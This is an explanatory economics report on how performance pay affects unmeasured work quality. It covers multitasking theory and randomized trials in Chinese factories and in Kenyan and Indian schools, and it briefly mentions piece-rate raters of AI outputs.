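# Performance pay and unmeasured work quality: evidence from schools, workplaces and the rating of AI outputs

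## What is a spillover from performance pay?

Performance pay is pay that depends on a measure of what a worker produces or achieves. The measure rarely covers the whole job. At a small alarm-device factory in southeastern China, for example, a worker plugs a circuit wafer into a plastic shell, sticks on a label, brushes some of the parts, folds an instruction sheet and packs everything in a paper box. The factory counts the boxes each worker finishes. It checks at most one box in twenty for mistakes and keeps no record of who packed which box. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered workers in this factory and four others a bonus for quantity while tracking their mistakes.

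The boxes are the measured output, the part of the work that the pay formula counts. The label and the folded sheet belong to unmeasured quality, which is any part of the work that matters to the employer but that the formula leaves out. A spillover is a change in unmeasured quality caused by paying for measured output. It is negative if the bonus for boxes leads to more mistakes per box, and positive if it leads to fewer.

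Unmeasured quality can include more than the quality of the product. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991), the article behind most of the theory, mentions factory workers who must look after their machines as well as produce goods, and teachers who should encourage curiosity as well as teach the basic skills on standardized exams. Unmeasured quality can also include who benefits from the work. In *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, a randomized trial with the service that advises farmers in Punjab, Pakistan, one scheme tied pay to digital records of staff activity. Activity rose, mostly through repeat visits to the same farmers. Workers may move effort from the unpaid parts of a job to the paid part, a general risk that economists call the multitasking problem.

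The simplest kind of performance pay is the piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit produced. Flat pay is pay by the hour or month that does not vary with output. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a freelance writer earns a fee per word while a staff reporter on the same publication earns a fixed wage. IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework* adds that hourly pay is independent of output only in the short term. A slow worker on an hourly wage can still lose the job. Many schemes also mix types of pay. The Chinese bonus came on top of ordinary wages, and only for units above an hourly target. In some of the factories, the ordinary wage was itself a piece rate.

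Employers accept the risk to quality because performance pay can greatly raise output. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44 percent when the Safelite Glass Corporation, which installs car windshields, switched to piece rates.

The same trade-off arises for raters, whom companies pay to judge AI outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. When raters earn a piece rate, a fixed sum per judgement, the company can count the judgements exactly but sees little of how much care went into each one. Those judgements help to train AI systems, so careless ones can make the systems worse.

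Economists also use "spillover" for effects on other workers, but this report uses it for effects on the uncounted parts of a worker's own job. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* cites Australian manufacturing workers who helped colleagues less when promotion decisions stressed individual performance. Helping was an uncounted part of each worker's own job, so its decline is a spillover in this report's sense. Any resulting change in the colleagues' output would be an effect on other workers and would need separate evidence.

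### Who can see the unmeasured part

"Unmeasured" covers three situations that call for different expectations.

Sometimes an employer can see the quality of work but does not pay for it. A head teacher may know which teachers shout at their classes, even where raises depend only on test scores. Workers then still have a reason to protect quality, because the employer can take it into account when deciding on the next promotion or contract. Hong and colleagues suspect that this is why many earlier studies found little or no loss of quality. They point to an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John List in one of the same factories, where managers could observe the quality of the tasks and a bonus for quantity did not detectably reduce it.

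In other cases only the researchers see it. The Chinese managers had no defect figures for individual workers, and the workers knew that, but the research team had them for every worker and every hour.

There is also some quality that nobody sees. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired temporary workers to pack fundraising letters for a non-profit organization, and could count every mismatched address and missing bookmark. But the letters were meant to bring in donations, and too few recipients responded for the researchers to estimate how much each type of mistake cost, so they had to rely on the mistakes themselves as evidence.

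An aspect of quality can move from one of these situations to another when somebody finds a way to measure it. *Multitasking at work* describes a teacher's success in inspiring a love of learning as almost impossible to measure. Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, nonetheless asked pupils in Pakistan survey questions about it. The answers are an imperfect measure, but they give researchers data to compare.

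Workers act on what they believe their employer can see. The letter packers had taken a two-day job through an agency, so unlike someone with years in the same job, they could not know how closely anyone would check their work. Supervisors collected the finished envelopes every hour but left the accompanying paperwork until the end of the day, which hinted that they would check the paperwork less closely.

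Hong and colleagues cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees, who advise journals on whether to publish an article, for meeting a deadline. The referees submitted their reports faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. This only suggests a spillover onto anonymous work, since a shorter report is not necessarily a worse one.

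### How researchers observe what the pay formula omits

A convincing study of hidden quality needs accurate data on quality. But as Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out, if accurate data exist, the manager usually has them too, and can pay for quality directly or punish its absence. The multitasking problem is therefore least likely to show in the workplaces with the best records. Researchers can get around this by collecting data with more effort and expense than any employer would normally think worthwhile.

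In the Chinese factories, secret inspectors examined every unit, either in a separate room or when the workers were off duty, and traced each defect to the person responsible. The workers did not know that an experiment was under way. If they had known about the inspectors, they would have had a reason to be careful, and the study would have measured quality under inspection instead of in ordinary conditions.

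The researchers measured quality by the defect rate, which is the number of defects a worker made in an hour divided by the number the worker could have made. Suppose a box can have up to five defects. A worker who packs 100 boxes in an hour could make 500 defects, so ten defects give a rate of 2 percent. If a bonus leads the worker to pack 120 boxes with twelve defects, the rate is still 2 percent. More faulty work leaves the factory, but the worker takes as much care with each box as before, so there is no spillover.

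Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also made sure that the assistants who checked the envelopes for errors did not know whether each envelope came from a worker on a piece rate or on flat pay, so the assistants' expectations about piece rates could not bias the count.

Schools need other measures, such as an exam that has no bearing on the teacher's pay. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied a Kenyan programme that rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' test scores. Scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated exams. The programme would have looked like a success if only the linked exams had been considered.

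Exams cannot test everything, so Brown and Andrabi combined several sources. Their team ran its own test a month after the pay contracts ended, and asked pupils about their love of learning, ethical behaviour, inquisitiveness and outlook on the wider world. It also recorded 6,800 hours of classroom video and scored it with a standard rubric that covers, among other things, harsh discipline, how much of the talking pupils do and time spent on test preparation. Teachers may behave better than usual when they notice a camera. If they do so to the same degree under every contract, the comparison between contracts is still valid, but the footage will overstate how well all of them usually behave.

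### Why researchers assign pay at random

Showing that pay changed quality takes more than good data on quality. Firms often introduce a new pay plan along with new training or recruitment methods, and *Multitasking at work* warns that any of these could cause the change that follows. Comparing pieceworkers with hourly workers at a single point in time is also unreliable, because piece rates tend to attract more productive people, and the two groups would probably differ even under the same pay plan.

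Random assignment deals with both difficulties. It removes systematic differences between the groups, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the intervention (Kraft, 2020). *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2012) describes how researchers in Kenya randomly divided one hundred rural schools into fifty with the incentive programme and fifty without. Chance can still leave two groups somewhat different, particularly small ones, so researchers use statistical tests to judge how far luck could explain a result.

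The estimated effect of a bonus also depends on the comparison used. Every worker in the Chinese experiment received a letter. A randomly chosen half were told about the bonus, while the rest were only encouraged to work hard. The groups then swapped. In the 2015 draft's estimates, workers produced 25.6 percent more per hour with the bonus than before any letters went out, and 9.4 percent more with encouragement alone. The bonus itself therefore accounts for about 16 percentage points of the increase, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated its effect by more than half.

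Brown and Andrabi guarded against a similar error. They compared two kinds of performance raise, one based on test scores and the other on a manager's rating, with a flat raise of 5 percent. Teachers on the flat raise also received information about their performance, so feedback alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

Random assignment identifies what caused a change within an experiment, but the result may not hold in other jobs or over the long run. A typical session in the Chinese factories lasted three days, and workers could treat the bonus as a one-off chance. Sessions this short can't show whether workers would keep up the same pace, or the same neglect, for a year.

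### What an effect in standard deviations means

Factory studies can report boxes and defects. School studies use tests with arbitrary scales, on which "four points higher" means nothing to an outsider, so researchers usually convert their results into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The conversion is:

effect size = (average with the programme − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

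In a worked example from *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026), children in a reading programme read 20 words a minute and children outside it read 15. If the standard deviation (SD) in the comparison group is 10 words, the effect is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5 SD.

Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) are easier to picture as percentiles. Von Hippel, in *Multiply by 37 (or Divide by 0.023)*, suggests multiplying the effect by 37 to estimate the gain in percentile points for students who are not near the top or bottom. An effect of 0.1 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The same effect moves a student near the bottom by fewer percentile points. Kraft calculates that 0.23 SD takes a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, but from the 10th only to the 15th.

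Both kinds of performance raise in Brown and Andrabi's study increased test scores by 0.09 SD, which is a respectable result for a field experiment. Effects of around 0.2 SD are "small" by an old convention, but Kraft considers that convention badly out of date for education because it is based on a few tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. He cites a review of 141 large randomized trials in which the average effect was 0.06 SD.

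Effects reported in standard deviations (SD) need to be compared cautiously across studies, even though they share a unit. Rossiter and colleagues found that one extra word per minute could equal anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study, largely because the spread of scores varied so much between groups of children. Two effects of 0.1 SD on different tests may be quite different amounts of learning. It is safer to compare groups that took the same test.

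### Quality may fall, hold steady or rise

Studies have found that quality can fall, stay about the same or rise when workers are paid for quantity. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, the published version of the factory experiment, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) found that workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance alone) only among those whose ordinary wage was flat. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues list several studies in which quality was about the same under a piece rate as under flat pay. In their own study, workers packing letters made fewer serious errors on a piece rate than on an hourly wage, and packed about as many envelopes.

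A pay scheme with a negative spillover can still be worthwhile. An employer may accept a few more crooked labels in return for many more boxes, but would object more to a loose windshield. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends partly on the value of the lost quality, which studies of defects seldom include.

A finding of no change is the hardest to interpret. Pay may not have affected quality. Workers may also have protected quality because they thought the boss was watching, in which case the finding would not carry over to a job where nobody checks. Or the measure may have been too crude to detect a change. Kraft notes that an unreliable measure shrinks an effect in standard deviations, because random error widens the spread of scores that researchers divide by. This problem is especially likely with unmeasured quality, which often went unmeasured because it was hard to measure well.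 A survey of children's curiosity could miss a loss that a good arithmetic test would detect, even if the true losses were the same size.

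## What does theory predict, and when does the prediction reverse?

Older economic theory treated a job as a single task. It predicted that workers would put in more effort if employers paid more for measured output. The main drawback was risk, because output depends partly on luck and most people dislike pay that does too. An employer who could measure effort exactly would avoid this problem and should therefore pay for every unit of effort. Yet many employers with good measures pay a fixed wage, and Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why. One of their examples is home remodelling. Builders often finish late, which can badly disrupt a household, but contracts seldom tie pay to the completion date, even though it is easy to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a builder also has to be careful, polite and helpful, and that paying for speed affects these qualities too.

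### How a worker divides effort

In a two-task version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into quantity and how much into quality. The employer values both but can measure only quantity, so the employer pays a fixed sum plus a piece rate. Effort burdens the worker with fatigue, boredom or lost time. The worker picks the combination that maximizes pay minus this burden.

A worker on flat pay still does some work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. Hong and colleagues, who adapted the model for their factory experiment, add that workers may care about the firm. What workers do without a bonus matters much more when they have two tasks than when they have one, because a piece rate can reduce the care they would otherwise take voluntarily.

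A small example shows how. Let x be the change in quantity effort from its level under flat pay, and y the change in quality effort. Suppose that each unit of effort produces one unit of quantity or quality, and that moving away from the flat-pay levels costs the worker

cost = x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy

The squared terms make large changes disproportionately harder than small ones. If k is positive in the last term, the cross term kxy, more effort on quantity makes effort on quality harder, and economists call the two efforts substitutes. If k is negative, more effort on one makes the other easier, and they are complements.

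With a piece rate of 3, the worker gains 3x minus the cost. At the best choice, one more unit of quantity effort costs exactly the 3 that it earns. One more unit of quality effort earns nothing, so the worker adjusts quality until a little more or less of it would make no difference to the cost. These two conditions are

x + ky = 3

y + kx = 0

The second gives y = −kx, and putting that into the first gives x = 3/(1 − k²).

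| k | Change in quantity effort (x) | Change in quality effort (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 4 | −2 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 3 | 0 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 4 | +2 |

Quantity rises by 4 whether the spillover is negative or positive, so an employer who looked only at quantity could not tell the two cases apart.

When k is 0.5, the worker neglects quality because doing so makes it easier to work fast. A worker who had to keep quality constant would choose x = 3 and gain 4.5. If the worker instead cuts quality effort by 2, the best choice of x rises to 4 and the gain rises to 6. A higher piece rate enlarges the rise in speed and the fall in quality by the same proportion, but does not reverse either one.

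Whether the employer gains depends on what quality is worth. With k at 0.5, the employer gets four more units of quantity and two fewer of quality. If a unit of quality is worth v units of quantity, the net change before paying any bonus is 4 − 2v, so the employer loses whenever v is more than 2. This threshold is the same at any piece rate, because the worker always gives up one unit of quality for every two extra units of quantity.

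Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best piece rate for the employer and the worker taken together, leaving the fixed part of pay to settle how they share the gain. If the employer can measure quantity perfectly, their formula reduces in this example to

best piece rate = value of a unit of quantity − k × value of a unit of quality

Suppose a unit of quantity or of quality is worth 6 to the employer. The best piece rate is then 6 if the efforts do not interact, but only 3 if k is 0.5. If k is −0.5, the best rate is 9, more than a unit of quantity is worth, because each extra unit of quantity brings half a unit of quality with it.

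The prediction depends on how quantity and quality interact in the worker's costs. A clock with a loose hand may be worthless to the factory, making quantity and quality complements for the factory, but a hurried worker can still fit the hands badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula includes the cross term in the worker's costs but not the equivalent term in the employer's benefits.

The theory allows k to be positive or negative. Hong and colleagues assume that it is positive, so their version predicts a loss of quality. In some jobs, the sign might change with the pace of work. A packer who lays out the parts in order may pack faster and make fewer mistakes, but near top speed every extra box leaves less time to check the last one. Here, a small bonus could improve quality and a large one could harm it. The worked example holds k constant only to keep the algebra short.

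### Why flat pay can be best even with a perfect measure

In the earlier case where k is 0.5 and a unit of quantity is worth 6, the best piece rate is zero if a unit of quality is worth 12. If quality is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative rate, meaning that the employer would like to charge the worker for each box. This is rarely practical, because a worker who lost money on every box could throw some away or never hand them in. The best the employer can do is pay nothing per box, which is flat pay.

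Even when the count of boxes is exact and unaffected by luck, the employer does best to ignore it, because nobody can measure quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less rewarding. An employer who can't measure quality can encourage it only in the second way.

They get a more extreme result when they treat attention as a single stock that the worker can divide freely between tasks. In the example, this means setting k to 1, so the cost becomes (x + y)²/2 and depends only on the total. The worker's two conditions are now x + y = 3 and x + y = 0, which cannot both hold. The worker always gains by moving another minute from quality to quantity, until quality gets no attention. Even a tiny piece rate has this effect.

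Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the home builder, also assuming that a job done with no care or courtesy is worthless to the owner. A builder on a fixed fee gains nothing by favoring speed or care, and so is willing to divide the working day as the owner wishes. With a bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their attention into speed. Flat pay is therefore best, even for a builder who does not mind risk. Commercial construction contracts often include clauses about timing. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the work being more standardized, so that the buyer can specify and monitor its quality.

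This argument rests on strong assumptions. Few jobs let people switch effort between tasks without friction, and a box with a crooked label still has some value. With k at 0.5, the loss of quality is gradual, and some piece rate is worth paying as long as quality is worth less than twice as much as quantity. The argument also assumes that workers do as they are asked when they have nothing to gain or lose by it. Without these assumptions, the theory supports a weaker claim, that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it.

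Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with patterns in the contracts that firms use. When they wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after paying the chain, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. According to the theory, franchisees can safely face strong incentives to sell because they also own the long-run value of the business and will look after it. A salaried manager with the same incentives might run the place down. The pattern fits the theory, but it only shows which contracts firms choose. A field experiment can test how salaried managers would respond to a commission.

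The theory also offers a remedy that relies on dividing the work differently rather than changing the pay formula. If the tasks can be separated, an employer can give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on nearly flat pay. A school could have different teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking. The remedy fails where quality is a property of the item the employer counts. One worker cannot pack a box while another supplies the care, and one rater cannot score an AI output while another supplies the judgement.

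### When the measure misses the goal

Paying for a measure can also misdirect effort even when the tasks do not compete. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their risk, which is how much luck affects the measure, and their distortion, which is the mismatch between what a pay formula rewards and what the employer values.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version of Baker's model. A worker can engage in two activities, in amounts a₁ and a₂. Apart from luck,

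goal = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

A unit of the first activity adds f₁ to the employer's goal and g₁ to the measure, and a unit of the second adds f₂ and g₂. Each activity takes effort, and doing more of one makes the other neither harder nor easier. A worker who earns b for each point on the measure will then do g₁b of the first activity and g₂b of the second. The values of f₁ and f₂ do not affect the worker's choice, because the worker earns nothing for adding to the employer's goal.

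The best bonus rate is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

Gibbons splits this into scale and alignment by drawing the two pairs of numbers as arrows. Scale is the length of the goal arrow divided by the length of the measure arrow. It only affects how large the bonus per point should be, which is smaller if a little effort adds many points to the measure. Alignment depends on the angle between the arrows. Paying for the measure is as good as paying for the goal when the arrows point the same way, but no bonus on the measure is worth paying when they are at right angles. If the goal depends equally on both activities but the measure picks up only the first, the angle is 45 degrees, and the best bonus on the measure achieves half of the gain that a bonus on the goal would bring.

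In this model, the neglected activity gets no encouragement but does not shrink, so the employer only misses out on what it could have added. Distortion does active harm when the measure rewards something that damages the goal. Gibbons cites the American retailer Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized. Some mechanics talked customers into repairs their cars did not need, and Sears dropped the commission in 1992.

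The Sears case also illustrates a model that Baker developed at about the same time as Holmstrom and Milgrom's and published in 1992. In Baker's model, workers know something about the situation that the employer does not. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's summary, an imperfect measure then leads workers to put their effort into the wrong situations, so the best incentives are weaker than older theory suggested. A mechanic, for example, can tell whether a brake is worn, and profit per repair is a reasonable measure of good work when it is but a terrible one when the brake is sound.

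A measure that has closely tracked the goal in the past can still be a poor basis for pay. Baker's model shows why, and Gibbons explains it with company accounts. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run decisions, so a manager whose pay depends on them has a reason to neglect the long run, however high the correlation was. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, recount Baker's example of a school system that sets standardized tests. The scores are informative when they are not used to motivate teachers. Once pay depends on them, teachers have a reason to teach to the test, and the scores become less informative.

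Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may have reason to pursue good scores even on flat pay. Good scores can make a teacher look talented, which may lead to a later raise or a better class. The flat-pay group in an experiment may therefore have some distortion too, and the experiment estimates only how much the bonus adds.

### When workers were doing little to begin with

So far the worker has had something to lose from a change of focus: a decent level of unpaid care, or time well spent. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, were planning a trial in Indian schools where this was in doubt, and they used a version of Baker's model to think it through. Teachers divide their time between t₁ hours of good teaching and t₂ hours of activities meant to raise exam scores, such as drilling, coaching on likely questions and perhaps cheating. Learning (H) and the score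 (P) are, luck aside,

H = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂

P = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂

According to Muralidharan and Sundararaman, most education experts believe that good teaching raises learning more than drilling does (f₁ > f₂), but that drilling raises the test score more (g₂ > g₁). Teachers also feel uncomfortable when their total effort falls below a norm, and on flat pay they supply roughly that amount. If time spent on teaching and time spent on drilling are substitutes, it is easy to construct cases in which the school should pay no bonus and accept what teachers produce at that level of effort.

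Incentive pay may still do good when it distorts teachers' effort, provided that they were doing very little before, an observation Muralidharan and Sundararaman credit to the economist Derek Neal. The gain from extra effort can then outweigh the loss from misdirecting it.

Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 unit of learning and an hour of drilling adds 0.2. A conscientious teacher who spends ten hours on good teaching and none on drilling produces 10 units. If a bonus for test scores leads this teacher to switch to two hours of good teaching and eight of drilling, learning falls to 2 + (0.2 × 8) = 3.6. But if another teacher was doing three hours of good teaching and nothing else, and the bonus also leads them to do two hours of good teaching and eight of drilling, learning rises from 3 to 3.6.

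| Teacher | Hours before (t₁, t₂) | Hours with bonus (t₁, t₂) | Learning before | Learning with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 10, 0 | 2, 8 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Doing little | 3, 0 | 2, 8 | 3 | 3.6 |

Scores go up in both classrooms. If an hour of good teaching adds 1 point to the score and an hour of drilling adds 2, the conscientious teacher's pupils rise from 10 points to 18 but learn about a third as much as before.

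The second teacher's good teaching still falls from three hours to two, so the spillover onto good teaching is negative. Learning rises only because of the seven extra hours of work. This reversal differs from the one that complements produce, in which quality effort itself rises. The seven extra hours add only 0.6 units of learning, less than a tenth of what the same hours of good teaching would have added. Neal argues that a distorting bonus can be better than leaving things as they are, but that doesn't make the bonus the best use of the money.

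A bonus can also have a positive spillover when effort starts out very low. A teacher who is often absent has to come to school to do either kind of teaching. If the bonus gets that teacher into the classroom, good teaching might rise from one hour to two while drilling rises from zero to eight.

The harm from distortion also depends on how much less pupils learn from an hour of drilling than from an hour of good teaching. If an hour of drilling added 0.9 units of learning instead of 0.2, the conscientious teacher's switch would cut learning only from 10 to 9.2. Muralidharan and Sundararaman thought that both conditions might favour incentives in India. A national study had found that on any given day a quarter of primary school teachers were absent and less than half were doing any teaching. Exams are so central to Indian schooling that good teaching and exam preparation may not differ much,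 and frequent tests may even help pupils remember material that the tests leave out. These arguments gave reason for hope but were not evidence. In the trial, however, scores also rose in subjects that carried no bonus.

### What experiments can test

The theory predicts how workers will respond to a given pay plan and which plan an employer should choose. Experiments with pay mostly test workers' responses. Hong and colleagues state that they leave the employer's choice aside.

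Quality should fall if the two efforts are substitutes, if workers were taking some care without being paid for it, and if nothing else gives them a reason to keep it up. Researchers cannot observe k directly, but they can learn its sign by paying a second group of workers for quality alone. If that slows the workers down, the tasks compete and a piece rate for quantity should harm quality, whereas if it speeds them up, a piece rate should improve quality. In the worked example, a rate of 3 for quality effort and nothing for quantity would raise quality by 4 and lower quantity by 2, the mirror image of the first result. This symmetry follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations. In a real factory, the exact numbers would depend on how researchers measured effort, but the sign should hold.

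Quality could rise under a piece rate even where the tasks compete, if workers take the piece rate as a sign that the employer will check their work closely, an idea that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explore. A rise in quality therefore does not by itself show that the efforts are complements. A trial can separate the two explanations by telling a random half of the workers exactly how much checking to expect.

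Researchers can also vary at random whether the employer sees the quality of each person's work. If quality falls only when it is hidden, then workers were keeping it up out of concern for raises and promotion. Researchers also need to account for rules about faulty work. Hong and colleagues note that the windshield installers in Lazear's study had to refit defective windshields at their own cost. Such a rule in effect rewards quality, so good quality under it does not count against the theory. In the example with k at 0.5, a reward of 1.5 per unit of quality effort, or an equivalent penalty, would keep quality at its old level, and quantity would rise by 3 instead of 4.

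The effect of a new bonus may also depend on existing pay. Hong and colleagues expected a bonus to raise output less among workers who already earned a piece rate, since they would already be working near their limit. That prediction requires an extra assumption about how quickly added effort becomes harder. In the worked example, an additional 3 per unit has the same effect whatever the worker earned before, so a weak response among pieceworkers is more a test of that assumption than of the multitasking problem.

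To test the role of low starting effort, researchers need to record effort before they announce the bonus, then compare workers who started low with others who started equally low but were not offered it. Comparing the same workers before and after would overstate the bonus's effect, because some who had a bad week when the records began would have improved anyway. If Neal is right, the bonus should help the employer's goal most among those who were doing least, and may harm it among the conscientious. The researchers also need a measure of that goal outside the pay formula, like the unrelated exams in Kenya.

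Finally, the bonus has to raise the quantity of paid work. In the model, quality changes only because quantity does, by −k times as much, so a bonus too small or too confusing to raise quantity should not change quality either. A trial in which neither changed would not test whether the tasks compete.

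## Did paying for exam results improve learning beyond the exams?

The Kenyan and Indian trials mentioned earlier both rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam results and also gave pupils tests that didn't count toward the rewards. Scores on these extra tests barely changed in Kenya but rose in India.

### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a programme that the Dutch charity International Child Support ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. The charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools, which researchers picked at random from 100 that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help. Teachers there had secure jobs, and their salaries depended mostly on education and experience. About one teacher in five was absent during unannounced visits to the comparison schools.

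The prizes were household goods, which the charity thought more acceptable than cash. They ranged from bed linen worth about $26 for fourth prize to a suit worth about $51 for first, or 21 to 43 percent of a typical month's salary. All the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received the same prize. Schools could win for either a high average score or an improved average in the government's district exams, and 24 of the 50 schools won a prize.

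A school can raise its average by keeping weak pupils away on exam day. To prevent this, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start of the programme. It gave those who missed the exam 0 in English and 15 out of 100 in each of the six other subjects, where blind guessing would earn about 25.

By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 SD higher than the comparison schools on the formula that decided the prizes. Most of this gain came from the share of pupils who sat the exam, which was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools. The dropout rate did not change, so the extra candidates were enrolled pupils who would otherwise have skipped the exam, which cost about $2 to sit.

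The contribution of these extra candidates is simple to work out. The average mark was 38, with a standard deviation of 12.2. A pupil who missed the exam counted as 12.9, the average of six 15s and a zero. A pupil who turned up and earned an average mark therefore added about 25 marks, or 2.06 SD. The two parts of the gain are

from more pupils sitting the exam = 0.070 × 2.06 = 0.144 SD

from higher marks = 0.59 × 0.136 = 0.080 SD

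where 0.59 is the share of pupils who sat the exam and 0.136 SD is the estimated rise in their marks. The total, 0.224 SD, is close to the measured gain, and participation accounts for about two-thirds of it.

The rule that protected weak pupils thus also gave teachers an easy way to compete for the prizes, which was to get more pupils to sit the exam. To gain as much from a pupil already sitting it, a teacher would have had to raise that pupil's mark by about 25. Getting more pupils to sit the exam may have some value, since it gives them practice for the national exam that decides who goes to secondary school, but it is not evidence that anyone learned more.

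### Learning outside the Kenyan exams

International Child Support also set its own free exams, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year, these exams covered English and maths, and pupils had to write in most of the answers instead of choosing from a list. The programme's estimated effect on these exams was −0.02 SD, compared with 0.14 SD on the government exams.

These two results are weak evidence of teaching to the test, though they are consistent with it. The gain on the government exams was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the gap between the two effects was not significant. The margin of error on the unlinked exams runs from a loss of about 0.14 SD to a gain of about 0.11 SD, so the results don't rule out a modest improvement in learning.

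The format of the questions may also help explain why the results differed between the government's and the charity's exams. Almost all the government exams were multiple choice, and teachers in exam preparation sessions told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. In the first year, when the charity's exams were also multiple choice, the estimated effects on the two sets of exams were nearly the same, at about 0.05 SD, and neither was statistically significant. In the second year, the format of the charity's exams changed and the effect on them disappeared. That year's English exam still had four fairly hard multiple-choice questions alongside 70 that required a written answer. Pupils in prize schools were 3.6 percentage points more likely to get a multiple-choice question right and 2.2 points more likely to get a written one right. The relative improvement on multiple choice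 was statistically significant, but it is based on only four questions.

Teachers' behavior also points to coaching. Teachers in the prize schools were no more likely to be at school, and pupils did not report more homework. Classroom observers saw no clear difference in teachers' use of blackboards or their energy. But headmasters reported that exam preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays were 7.4 percentage points more common. In Glewwe and colleagues' data, exam scores were much higher where these sessions were held, while teacher attendance made far less difference. That comparison was not randomized, but it suggests why a teacher who wanted a prize might add a revision class rather than come to school more often.

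Even so, nothing outside the exams measurably got worse. Glewwe and colleagues note that broader learning should have suffered if coaching had taken effort away from it. The best estimate of the spillover onto broader learning in Kenya is therefore close to zero. This may be partly because teachers were putting in little effort to begin with, so they could run revision classes in time they weren't spending on teaching anyway.

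### Bonuses for maths and language in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran the Indian trial in 300 government primary schools, representative of rural schools in the state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for the progress of their own pupils. In another 100, all the teachers in a school could earn the same bonus for the progress of the whole school. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. The schools had about three teachers each, and one teacher usually taught every subject to a grade.

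Teachers earned 500 rupees, or about $11, for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores. In the first year, the first five points did not count, because pupils took the starting test just after the summer holiday, when they had forgotten some of what they had learned. A ten-point improvement that year paid 2,500 rupees, when the average monthly salary was about 8,000. The researchers set the rate so that the average bonus would be about 3 percent of annual pay.

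Every pupil's progress counted towards the average, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on children near a pass mark. A pupil who took the first test but missed the last one counted as having made no progress or, in the second year, as having dropped five points. These penalties were much smaller than the Kenyan ones, and bonus and comparison schools did not differ significantly in how many pupils missed the final tests.

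After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 SD ahead in maths and 0.17 SD ahead in language. Pupils at every starting level were ahead by at least 0.1 SD. Pupils in the bonus schools were also 0.11 SD ahead in science and 0.18 SD ahead in social studies, although scores in these subjects did not affect pay. In the first year, schools heard about the science and social studies tests only a week beforehand. In the second year, they knew the tests were coming and would not count towards bonuses.

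The trial also compared bonuses with other ways of spending the money. Muralidharan and Sundararaman gave other randomly chosen schools either an extra teacher on a temporary contract or a cash grant for materials. Over two years, these schools improved by about 0.09 SD and the bonus schools by 0.22 SD, although the bonuses cost about a quarter less. The comparison covers only maths and language, the subjects that the bonuses rewarded.

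### Drilling or learning

Higher scores in the subjects that counted towards bonuses could still have come from drilling, since a teacher who remembers last year's questions can rehearse the answers with the class. Muralidharan and Sundararaman therefore separated questions that had appeared in any earlier test from new ones. In the second year, pupils in bonus schools scored 4.3 percentage points higher on the repeated questions and 3.9 points higher on the new ones, and the gap between these two gains was small enough to be chance. Leaving out the repeated questions barely changed the estimated effect of the bonuses.

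They made the same kind of comparison between multiple-choice and free-response questions, because guessing well helps mainly with multiple choice. In the second year, pupils gained 4.2 percentage points on multiple choice and 3.7 on free response. The difference between formats was statistically significant in only one of six comparisons. That was second-year language, where pupils gained 4.2 points on multiple choice and 2.7 on free response. Better exam technique may explain some of the multiple-choice gain, but it can't easily explain the improvement on free-response questions.

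About 30 percent of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. A child who had only memorized textbook exercises should struggle with these. Pupils in the bonus schools improved about as much on the conceptual questions as on textbook-style ones.

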